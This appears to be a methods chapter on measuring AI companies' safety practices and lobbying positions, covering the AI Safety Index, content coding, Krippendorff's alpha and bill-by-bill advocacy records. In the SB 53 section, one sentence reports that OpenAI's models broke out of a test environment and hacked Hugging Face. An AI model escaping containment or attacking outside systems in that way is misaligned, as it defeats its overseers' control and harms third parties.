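The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish individual grades or their standard deviations. Keeping the grades confidential may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but outsiders can't calculate how far the reviewers agree, or how reliable their average grade is. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the seven reviewers' average would be 0.88 if their grades correlated at 0.5, but only 0.64 if they correlated at 0.2.

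The published comments show that reviewers disagreed at least about how to interpret missing evidence. On Governance and Accountability, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

Outsiders can still work out how sensitive the ranking is to individual reviewers' grades. If one of seven reviewers raised a company by a full grade in every domain, such as from C to B, its overall score would rise by 1/7, or about 0.14. The next table shows how many reviewers would have to do this for the lower-ranked company in each pair to overtake the higher-ranked one.

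| Neighbouring companies | Gap | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 3 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | 5 |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 4 |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 2 |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 2 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 1 for a near tie, 2 to overtake |

The large gaps in the ranking look reliable. Five of the seven reviewers would have to change their minds about Meta before it passed Google DeepMind, and four would have to change theirs about Z.ai before it passed Meta. The order of the bottom five companies is much less certain, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied. Journalists who emphasize a one-place difference among these companies are probably reading too much into it.

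These counts assume that all reviewers have equal influence, which they don't, because not everyone graded every domain. A reviewer's average effect on a company's score is 0.14. If each domain had four reviewers, someone who graded all six domains would move the score by 0.25, and someone who graded only one would move it by 0.04. The table also assumes that reviewers change their view of one company and no others.

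Publishing the standard deviation of the grades for each company and domain would answer most of these questions without revealing who gave which grade. It wouldn't show whether reviewers disagreed about the facts or about how much each indicator should count. The reviewers would have to grade each indicator separately to show that.

### Seven readers of the same evidence

Because all the reviewers work from the same sheets, a mistake or slant in a sheet can affect all their grades. The sheets also contain the staff's own judgements. In the Existential Safety sheet, the staff begin the entry for Anthropic by saying they found no explicit strategy for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. They add that Anthropic has arguably become the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. The published results describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having "no explicit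 safety strategy", which is nearly the staff's wording.

The reviewers may well have reached that conclusion for themselves, since they know the field and could follow the links in the sheets. But seven low grades based on the same summary are weaker evidence than seven based on separate research. Unlike a placement survey, though, the index publishes its evidence, so a critic can check a sheet line by line.

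The Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A better summary of the evidence wouldn't remove this limitation.

### Companies that did not answer the questionnaire

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the 2026 questionnaire, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and the other three received the only Fs in the edition. These grades alone do not establish that refusing to answer earns a company an F, or that companies with poor safety records refuse to answer.

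The Summer 2025 edition is evidence against both conclusions, at least as general rules. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered for that edition. Anthropic ranked first without answering, and Zhipu AI received an F despite answering. In 2026, Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored almost exactly the same as Z.ai, which did.

Failing to answer the survey directly lowers a company's score, because participation is an indicator in Information Sharing. With equal weights, moving from F to A on that indicator would add 0.07 to a company's overall score. This could have raised xAI's grade from an F to a D-, since its score would have risen from 0.65 to 0.72 and the boundary is 0.70. DeepSeek and Mistral would still have failed by a wide margin.

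The indirect effect is probably larger. When a company publishes little and ignores the questionnaire, reviewers have almost nothing to grade, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company can therefore get an F because reviewers saw no evidence of a safeguard, even if the safeguard exists. This may be a reasonable way to grade a company that asks for the public's trust, but it is a bad way to estimate the company's position because it treats missing information as a score at the bottom of the scale.

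Answering can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI disclosed in its reply that it has no written requirement to notify any external body of serious risks or incidents, which gives reviewers a reason to mark it down. A company that doesn't reply avoids such admissions. Companies can also answer selectively. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the detailed questions on whistleblowing by replying that nothing had changed since the previous year.

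### Who the reviewers are

The Future of Life Institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The 2026 panel consisted of Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin–Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. The panel combined technical and policy knowledge, and no member's published biography mentions a job at an AI developer.

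The panellists' views on catastrophic risk vary less. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, Revanur's organisation campaigns for regulation, and none of the biographies describes a sceptic. Researchers therefore can't test for bias by comparing the scores of opposing camps, and the individual grades are secret in any case. The Institute, which convened the panel, isn't neutral either, since it organised the Superintelligence Statement and now counts a company's endorsement of it as an indicator of good conduct.

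A company whose leaders or founders share the panel's concerns can still get a poor grade. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only head of a graded company to sign the Superintelligence Statement, and two co-founders of xAI signed the statement that Krueger initiated. Both companies received an F for Existential Safety.

### Objections from Mistral and the case of the Chinese companies

Mistral, which came last, has objected that the index does not suit its approach. The objection has some merit in the Existential Safety domain. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has dismissed warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics", and a company that rejects a domain's premise is unlikely to publish the strategy that the domain rewards. An F in this domain therefore reflects Mistral's disagreement with the panel as well as its lack of preparation.

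This objection is much weaker elsewhere. Mistral also received an F for Current Harms, where reviewers found its benchmark results poor, and people can care whether a model resists misuse without believing in existential risk. In 2024, Mistral also signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but it hadn't published one by June 2026. On that point, the index grades Mistral against a standard the company had accepted.

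In its Summer 2025 report, the Institute called its own method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The method rewards self-governance and voluntary disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates generative AI. Language barriers may also have led the staff to miss evidence.

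The Institute has since tried to correct for this. The 2026 sheets describe Chinese laws, standards and policy guidance in each domain, and Zeng brings direct knowledge of China to the panel. But legal context can't distinguish one company from another. On incident reporting, the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are identical because they describe the law that applies to all three rather than anything the companies have done. The Institute therefore attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment.

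The two Chinese companies graded in both summer editions improved their scores, Z.ai by 0.26 and DeepSeek by 0.10, but Meta and Google DeepMind improved by about as much as Z.ai. The 2026 report concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, because its three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Those grades show that Western companies can fail too, but not that the method treats Chinese companies fairly, since a biased test can still fail some of the companies it favours.

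### An early judgement of sincerity

Before the index existed, Axios, Generation Lab and Syracuse University asked computer science professors whether the leaders of AI companies were sincere in their calls for regulation. Axios' *Expert survey* ran by email between 25 and 30 October 2023, and 216 professors at 67 of the top 100 American programmes responded. Of these, 56% described the leaders as extremely or somewhat disingenuous.

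The question concerned executives as a group, so the result can't distinguish OpenAI from Meta. It also doesn't show what the professors thought the executives were hiding. At the time, critics argued that large companies wanted regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. An executive with that motive would be disingenuous about his reasons but would want the rules, so a measure of positions should place him near the supportive end. An executive who called for regulation in public while hoping none would pass belongs near the opposite end, but a professor could describe both as disingenuous.

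Computer scientists also have no special insight into executives' motives. Axios acknowledges that their views may reflect an understanding of the technology more than expertise in politics. The 56% figure is good evidence that many academics distrusted the industry in late 2023, but comparing a particular company's statements with its record on bills is a better way to judge whether its support for regulation is sincere.

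## Coding what developers publish

Developers state much of what they want from regulators in letters to legislators, replies to consultations and posts on their own sites. Hand coding is content analysis in which people, not software, apply the codebook to these documents.

### Choosing the documents and the unit

The researcher lists the documents before reading them, so that striking quotations don't influence which ones are included. In a hypothetical study of laws on AI testing, the list might include every letter to a legislator, consultation reply and policy post that five developers published in 2025. Companies often publish the same argument twice, as a letter and as a blog post about the letter, so the researcher has to decide whether to count both.

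Researchers who code developers' statements also need a rule about who speaks for a company. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted public comments on American AI policy by type of sender. They moved a comment by a Microsoft engineer out of their "Big Tech" group because the engineer was giving a personal opinion. Chief executives are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute cites an X post in which Elon Musk backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as xAI's position on the bill. That is reasonable because Musk runs xAI, but the same rule would count every public remark by a chief executive as company policy.

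Coders next choose the unit, the piece of text that gets one code. It can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, and the choice can change the result. The subject line of OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's sponsor, ends in the word "OPPOSE", but in the second paragraph OpenAI affirms its support for federal regulation. A coder would record opposition for the letter as a whole but a mixture when coding it sentence by sentence. The mixture is misleading if the question is about this bill, because the sentence on federal regulation belongs to a different dimension.

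### Writing and testing the codebook

The codebook defines each code and gives examples of what belongs under it. For the invented study, it might contain four codes:

| Code | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The company asks for a testing law or a stricter version of one | "We urge the committee to pass this bill." |
| Conditional | The company would accept the law if legislators made stated changes | "We could support the bill without the audit clause." |
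| Oppose | The company asks legislators to reject, delay or override the law | "We ask the governor to veto this bill." |
| No direction | The company discusses testing laws but asks for nothing | "Legislators are debating how to test AI models." |

"No direction" applies to text that exists. If a company has published nothing about testing laws, the researcher should record its position as missing.

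Coders need a "conditional" code because AI developers attach conditions to many of their positions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. If the only codes were "support" and "oppose", one coder could reasonably record this position as support for a pause and another as opposition.

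Coders then try the codebook on documents outside the main collection, compare results and rewrite whatever caused trouble. Contradictory rules are a common problem. Carvão and colleagues' instructions list "compete with China" as a typical phrase of the "Accelerationist" category, which covers calls for speed and deregulation. A later rule assigns comments that stress American leadership in international competition to "National Security Hawk". A coder who reads that America must deregulate to compete with China could follow either instruction. (They allowed two labels per comment, which helps, but someone still has to choose which comes first.)

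The codebook also needs a rule for vague statements. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". This might mean the company is willing to pause, or it might commit the company to nothing. The codebook could require a sentence to name an action before coders assign it a direction, in which case they would code this one as "no direction".

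Once the rules are stable, two people code the same material without discussing it. Removing company names where possible helps, since a coder may read a sentence more charitably knowing that it comes from Anthropic rather than Meta. The second coder often codes only a random sample, because coding everything twice is expensive.

### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units that both coders labelled the same way, but with two codes even people who guess will agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

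α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders label ten statements "support" or "oppose". The first labels five "support" and five "oppose", the second labels four "support" and six "oppose", and they differ on one statement. Dₒ is then 1/10, or 0.10.

To find Dₑ, the researcher pools all twenty labels, nine "support" and eleven "oppose", and calculates how often two labels drawn at random would differ. The answer is 2 × 9 × 11/(20 × 19) = 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.52, or about 0.81. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, advised researchers to look for at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

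The correction matters most when nearly all the statements express the same position. If the first coder labels all ten "support" and the second labels nine "support" and one "oppose", they still agree on 90% of the statements. But the pool holds nineteen "support" labels and one "oppose", so Dₑ is 2 × 19 × 1/(20 × 19) = 0.10, and alpha is zero. The labels don't show that both coders can recognise opposition. This could easily happen with AI developers, which rarely say in public that they are against safety.

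Ten statements are also far too few to test agreement properly. If the coders had each found five of each kind but differed on two statements, alpha would have been only 0.62. With hundreds of statements, a single disagreement would hardly change alpha.

Alpha can also give more weight to more serious disagreements. If the codes are −1 for opposition, 0 for neutral and +1 for support, the researcher can square the differences, so that confusing support with opposition counts four times as much as confusing support with a neutral statement. She should calculate alpha before the coders discuss their disagreements, because agreement after discussion doesn't show how well the codebook works on its own. Like the experts in a survey, two coders can also make the same mistake, particularly if the same person trained them.

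### Counting mentions and coding direction

The Manifesto Project, whose founders included Ian Budge, the critic of expert surveys, is the best-known project for hand-coding political parties' election programmes. Its coders split each programme into "quasi-sentences", which make one statement each, and assign each to a category. The main results are the shares of the programme in each category.

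These shares mostly measure salience, or how much attention a party gives each subject. The founders thought parties compete mainly by stressing different subjects, not by taking opposite sides on the same one. Environmental protection, for example, has a category for favourable statements but none for hostile ones. Other subjects, such as European integration, have separate categories for favourable and unfavourable mentions, so a researcher can calculate whether a party leans for or against them.

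A study of AI developers needs separate codes for support and opposition on almost every topic, because the companies all talk about regulation but want different things from it. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, so a count of that word would treat them alike. Yet Anthropic endorsed a California bill, as the Future of Life Institute records, whereas OpenAI asked the state to rely on federal and international frameworks.

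After coding direction, the researcher still has to choose how to turn counts into a score. The three invented developers below each published 400 sentences.

| Developer | Support | Oppose | Mentions | (Support − oppose) / all sentences | (Support − oppose) / mentions | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 40 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −1.07 |

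Dividing by all sentences separates A from C, but it makes B look almost neutral because B rarely discusses the subject. The Manifesto Project's standard left–right scale works this way, subtracting the share of a programme in left-wing categories from the share in right-wing ones. Dividing by mentions gives A and B the same score, which is right if the researcher wants to measure position but not salience.

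Lowe and colleagues, who study how to scale coded political texts, proposed the log ratio in the last column. It is the natural logarithm of (support + 0.5)/(oppose + 0.5). Each additional sentence on one side changes the score by less than the one before, and the added halves pull scores based on few sentences towards zero. That pull is sensible for B, whose balance would fall from 0.50 to zero if a coder changed one of its three supportive sentences to "oppose". The same change would lower A's balance only to 0.45.

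### Companies' answers on the EU AI Act

Sometimes a government asks organisations for their positions directly, so researchers can skip part of this work. Before proposing the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the European Commission ran a public consultation from February to June 2020. It included open questions and closed questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) used the closed answers to compare businesses with other organisations. They quoted from the written submissions as illustrations but did not code them.

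The consultation drew 1,216 contributions. Tallberg and colleagues removed 460 that did not identify the organisation, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505 respondents, 201 were companies or business associations. They averaged each organisation's answers to six questions about possible harms, such as discrimination and threats to safety, into a score for concern. Six more questions, on how important it was to have mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, produced a score for regulatory stringency. Their regression models then predicted the following averages:

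| Type of organisation | Concern about AI (1–5) | Regulatory stringency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, but their scores were still much nearer to 5 than to 1. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies and their associations scored about 0.4 lower on concern than other businesses, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. On stringency they scored 4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

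The high averages may exaggerate support for regulation. One of the six questions on stringency was about clear rules on liability and safety. A company that wanted clear but lenient liability rules could honestly answer 5, and its answer would count as a preference for strict regulation. In the written comments, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", which suggests that this is a real possibility. Because the averages are so close to the top of the scale, organisations that want much stricter rules also can't score much higher, which may make the gap between businesses and campaigners look smaller than it is.

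The study's method is more useful than its data for measuring individual developers' positions. It reports types of organisation instead of named companies, only about a quarter of its businesses worked in technology, and the answers predate ChatGPT. But a regulator that put the same closed questions to every developer today would get comparable, dated answers, which would come close to the manifesto that companies otherwise lack. The questions would have to ask what position a developer takes ("should the law require this?") instead of how important it considers the issue.

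### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the White House asked the public for advice on a national plan for AI, and later published 10,068 responses. Carvão and colleagues at Harvard read 45 of these closely, including submissions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They used a language model to classify all the responses and corrected a few of its mistakes by hand. Their study is a working paper and has not gone through formal review.

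Because all the companies were answering the same request within a few weeks, their submissions are easier to compare than blog posts from different years. Carvão and colleagues found that the industry broadly favoured light regulation and American leadership but did not speak with one voice:

- OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state laws on AI.
- Anthropic was the main advocate of safety rules. It argued that, given evidence of critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test their models for them.
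- Microsoft and IBM stressed public trust and documentation, and favoured voluntary frameworks.
- Meta opposed export controls on open model weights (the files that let anyone run a model), while Anthropic wanted restrictions on some of them.

These findings are directly relevant to developers' support for binding rules and their preference for national or state law. The study's own categories are less helpful because they are six "worldviews" rather than positions on a scale, and a company can fit several at once. Anthropic appears as both a Safety Advocate and a National Security Hawk, and Meta as both an Accelerationist and an Open AI Innovator.

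The labels also combine different demands. OpenAI counts as an Accelerationist largely because it opposed a patchwork of regulations. Amazon has the same label, mostly on evidence about power lines and building permits, although it also endorsed "risk-based governance practices" developed with federal agencies. A company can want both faster permits for data centres and strict testing of the models that run in them. Using the label to measure opposition to safety regulation would probably place Amazon too close to OpenAI.

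Having many comments doesn't help much here either. Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 comments as vague or off-topic. Of the remaining 9,583, 9,318 belonged to "Civil Society", a group that includes private individuals, and only 16 came from Big Tech. Two or three people could code those 16 by hand in a few days and report alpha. The description of the close reading includes no measure of agreement between readers, so it is hard to know whether another team would have sorted the companies the same way.

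The audience probably influenced the submissions too. The request followed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so companies had an obvious reason to write about leadership and barriers. They might have stressed different points to a government that was drafting safety rules. Coders can record only the position that a company chose to present to this administration. Comparing the submissions with other documents, such as letters to state legislators, would show how much that position depended on the audience.

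### Recording positions bill by bill

Positions on actual bills are more specific than worldviews. An advocacy record lists whether each company supported or opposed each bill, with the evidence. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, have both kept such records for the leading developers. The Institute compiles its record for the policy indicator in its AI Safety Index, and covers the EU AI Act, SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and attempts to override state laws.

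Some entries are easy to code because the developer has taken a formal position. Organisations can register a position on a bill with the California legislature. AI Lab Watch reports that Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended" on SB 1047, Anthropic "Support If Amended" and Meta "Concerns". A letter's heading can also state the position clearly, as "SUPPORT" does in OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter about a bill to protect children who use chatbots.

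The two records nevertheless disagree about several positions in 2024 and 2025:

| Company and bill | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047, final version | Cautious support | Neutral |
| Anthropic on SB 53 | Support | Support |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | No public stance | Opposed |
| Meta on SB 53 | No public stance | Qualified approval after the legislature passed it |

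The disagreement about Anthropic and SB 1047 comes from a single letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute's summary includes only the first statement. AI Lab Watch considers both and argues that many people have read the letter as more supportive than it was. A codebook would need a code such as "leans towards support", with this letter as its example, because "conditional" wouldn't fit a company that was no longer asking for changes.

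Positions taken by trade associations are also hard to attribute to developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 records, Meta "opposed" the RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups", while "industry groups with ties to" Google opposed it. Both entries include Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Meta had helped to found one of these two groups and had a link to a third group, so its connection may have been stronger. But without a written rule, readers can't tell whether the different wording reflects that or is accidental.

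A reasonable rule would be to code a trade association's letter as the association's position and list its members separately. Members pay for lobbying they don't always agree with, and an association may adopt the position its most hostile members demand. A researcher who attributes the letter to one member should attribute it to every member that hasn't publicly disagreed.

The records also show how missing evidence can be reported as a finding. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote "No publicly available information found" for xAI on the EU AI Act and on overriding state laws. When it summarised these entries later that year, it changed both to "No public stance", which is a claim about the company rather than the search. If xAI had written to a European official and the letter wasn't online, the original entry on the EU AI Act would still be true, but the summary might be false.

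### How to code OpenAI on SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 into law on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The law requires developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework, and requires companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI's position on the bill is hard to code because the company's main statement at the time did not name it.

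The statement was a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, when the bill was still before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also asked for exemptions for smaller developers. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would therefore probably have met the state's requirements under its own proposal without doing anything more.

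Three defensible rules give three different codes:

- If a company must name a bill and say whether it should pass, OpenAI had no public stance. This is how the Future of Life Institute coded the letter under SB 53, though it quoted OpenAI's arguments under the separate heading of state legislation.
- If the coder asks what the bill would have required after the change the company wanted, the letter counts as conditional support or as opposition, depending on how much of the bill would have been left. AI Lab Watch chose opposition.
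- If the dimension is national against state law, the letter is easy to code, because Lehane plainly wanted federal and international frameworks to take precedence.

The first rule is the most reliable, because two coders will almost always agree on whether a letter names a bill. But under this rule a company can avoid a record of opposition by never mentioning the bill's number. The second rule is closer to what most people mean by a position, but coders will agree less often because they have to predict a law's effects. A researcher could publish the results of both. Each entry should include the request itself, so that readers who prefer another rule can recode it.

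The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI warned in the letter about "a patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without improving safety. The phrase comes from the post in which OpenAI (2025) announced the letter a day later. OpenAI argues for the same thing in both texts, so the error doesn't change its position. But the post is blunter, so someone who coded only the letter would see a milder statement of that position.

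A position also applies to a particular version of a bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that legislators made to SB 53 to address opponents' objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust certain rules. A company could have opposed the bill with audits and accepted it without them. A record with one cell per bill would either show this change as a contradiction or not show it at all.

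OpenAI then changed its public position. In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it announced on LinkedIn that it supported SB 53 and wanted it strengthened. It asked for a requirement to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity rules.

The code for 2025 determines whether the company is recorded as reversing its position on the bill or taking one for the first time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before, which supports coding a reversal. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also describes a reversal but dates the earlier opposition to 2024, which fits SB 1047 and not SB 53. A researcher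 who relied on that article would record opposition to the wrong bill. On balance, "opposed in effect, without saying so" seems the best description of OpenAI's position in August 2025, but a coder should mark it as an inference.

### Scoring safety frameworks

Safety frameworks suit content analysis better than most of what developers publish, because they are formal documents with a similar purpose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, the nonprofit whose earlier assessment the AI Safety Index had used. The unit was a whole framework, and the codebook listed 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

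Each framework received a score on every criterion, for a total of 780 judgements. The possible scores are 0% (not mentioned), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard). Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be and combined them into four equally weighted dimensions.

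| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
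| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues point out that the standard is deliberately demanding and that AI risk management is young. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore concerns promises that at least one competitor has already made.

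One researcher gave the initial scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably caught many mistakes, but the reviewers checked existing scores rather than producing their own, so there are no two independent sets from which to calculate alpha.

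The division of labour also makes comparisons between companies more reliable than comparisons between dimensions. The same person scored every company first within a dimension, so a strict scorer would have been strict with all of them, but the scorer changed from one dimension to another. The best existing practices add up to 75% in governance and no more than 54% in any other dimension. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. That is plausible, but a more generous scorer could have produced part of the difference.

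Small gaps in the overall ranking mean little. Meta leads Google DeepMind by about 0.75 points, judging by the dimension scores. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would change a company's overall score by 0.38 points, so two such changes would close the gap. The criteria don't count equally, so one change would sometimes be enough. Stelling and colleagues accept that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. But the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is far too large for a few borderline judgements to explain.

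Readers can check individual scores, because SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each one. Cohere's framework, for example, sets aside radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of self-replicating AI, on the grounds that research on them is methodologically immature. Yet Cohere scored no more than 10% on the criterion about justifying such exclusions. The checklist may require a fuller argument, but another scorer might have given 25%. A low score can also reflect a company's stated position. Cohere doubts that some catastrophic risks deserve priority, and companies score higher if they plan for those risks. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati developer that came third, a connection that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

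The choice of documents affects the results too. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered everything the companies had made public, which favoured those that publish a lot. The new one covers only the frameworks. As a result, Anthropic gets no credit for open-ended testing that it described in a 2022 paper unless it also commits to that testing in its framework. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so they predate the company's retreat from its pause commitment in version 3.0.

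The study excludes six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024 but had not published any. Counting them as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. That makes sense if the score is meant to measure what companies have committed to, because these six have made none of the commitments in the criteria. It doesn't if the score is meant to measure the quality of published frameworks.

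Stelling and colleagues name two further limits. They score whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could still score well if it clearly defined its danger thresholds but set them too high to prevent harm. They also take the text at face value, although a company may do more or less than it has written down. Under SB 53, a developer now risks fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious legal department might respond by replacing "will" with "may", which would lower the score even if the company's practice stayed the same.

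The scores are also a poor guide to what companies want from legislators. Meta ranked fourth of twelve, although it had lobbied against SB 1047, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored one point apart despite responding differently to SB 53 in 2025.

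## Coding press coverage

Newspapers sometimes report what developers leave out of their own documents, such as what their lobbyists asked for in private. Researchers who study political parties have long used news coverage to estimate parties' positions. *Electoral mobilisation in turbulent times* (Wang, Borbáth and Altiparmakis, 2026), for example, draws on a large dataset of media coverage of election campaigns in fifteen European countries from 1972 to 2023. No published dataset appears to use news coverage to estimate the positions of named AI developers. Existing studies of AI news measure other things, but they show what problems such a dataset would have to deal with.

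### From a news story to a score

The researcher first chooses outlets and dates. *Measuring party positions and issue salience from media coverage* (Helbling and Tresch, 2011) recommends using several newspapers with different editorial lines, such as a left-wing and a right-wing paper, or a quality paper and a tabloid. An election campaign is an obvious period for studying parties. A study of AI developers could instead cover the time from a bill's introduction to the governor's signature or veto.

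Coders then look for individual statements within each article. One of the two methods Helbling and Tresch describe, the core sentence approach, reduces a sentence to a speaker, an issue and a direction, scored from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour) with three steps in between. For example, "Developer A supports the testing bill but opposes its audit clause" contains two core sentences, scored +1 on the bill and −1 on audits.

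Political claims analysis is stricter, because a statement counts only if it reports a deliberate act by the speaker, such as a demand or criticism. "Developer A urged senators to pass the bill" would count, but "Developer A supports the bill" wouldn't, since it only attributes an opinion to the company. The stricter rule seems safer for coding companies' positions, because "supports" may be a reporter's summary of several years of mixed statements.

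The researcher attributes each statement to an organisation, scores it as 1 for support, −1 for opposition or 0 for neutral, and averages the scores. Suppose coders find eight statements by Developer A on the testing bill: five in support, two opposed and one neutral. The average is (5 − 2)/8, or 0.38, which suggests mild support. But with so few statements, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to the top of the scale, even if they were a random sample of everything the company said about the bill. Helbling and Tresch warn that media-based estimates need a huge number of coded items, partly because newspapers also quote people who disagree with their own party.

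### Whose statement it is

A story about a bill usually contains several voices, and only some of them belong to the company. In this invented example, three sentences from one article all concern Developer A:

| Sentence | Who is speaking | Direction | Developer A's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We urge the Senate to pass this bill," said Developer A's head of policy. | The company | +1 | Yes |
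| The company has spent years fighting safety laws. | The reporter | −1 | No |
| "They want this bill to fail," said a campaigner. | A critic | −1 | No |

A coder who attributed all three sentences to Developer A would score it −0.33 instead of +1. The reporter and the campaigner may both be right about the company, but their sentences are evidence of how other people see it.

Adendorf and Florczak (2022), in *Where Is My Party Now?*, solve this problem by keeping three datasets from newspaper coverage of elections in ten European countries between 2014 and 2019. The datasets cover what parties said about themselves, what parties said about other parties, and what journalists said about parties. Coders gave contradictory statements a separate code to distinguish them from neutral ones. They also recorded whether the speaker was the party leader, a member of parliament or someone else. Recording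 the speaker's role in the same way for AI developers would let a researcher recalculate a company's score without its chief executive's statements.

Paraphrases are harder to classify. "The company said it could not accept the audit clause" reports a statement by the company, but the reporter chose the words. Coders could include such sentences, mark them as paraphrases and check them against the original letter or speech if it is public. The researcher can then calculate the average with and without them.

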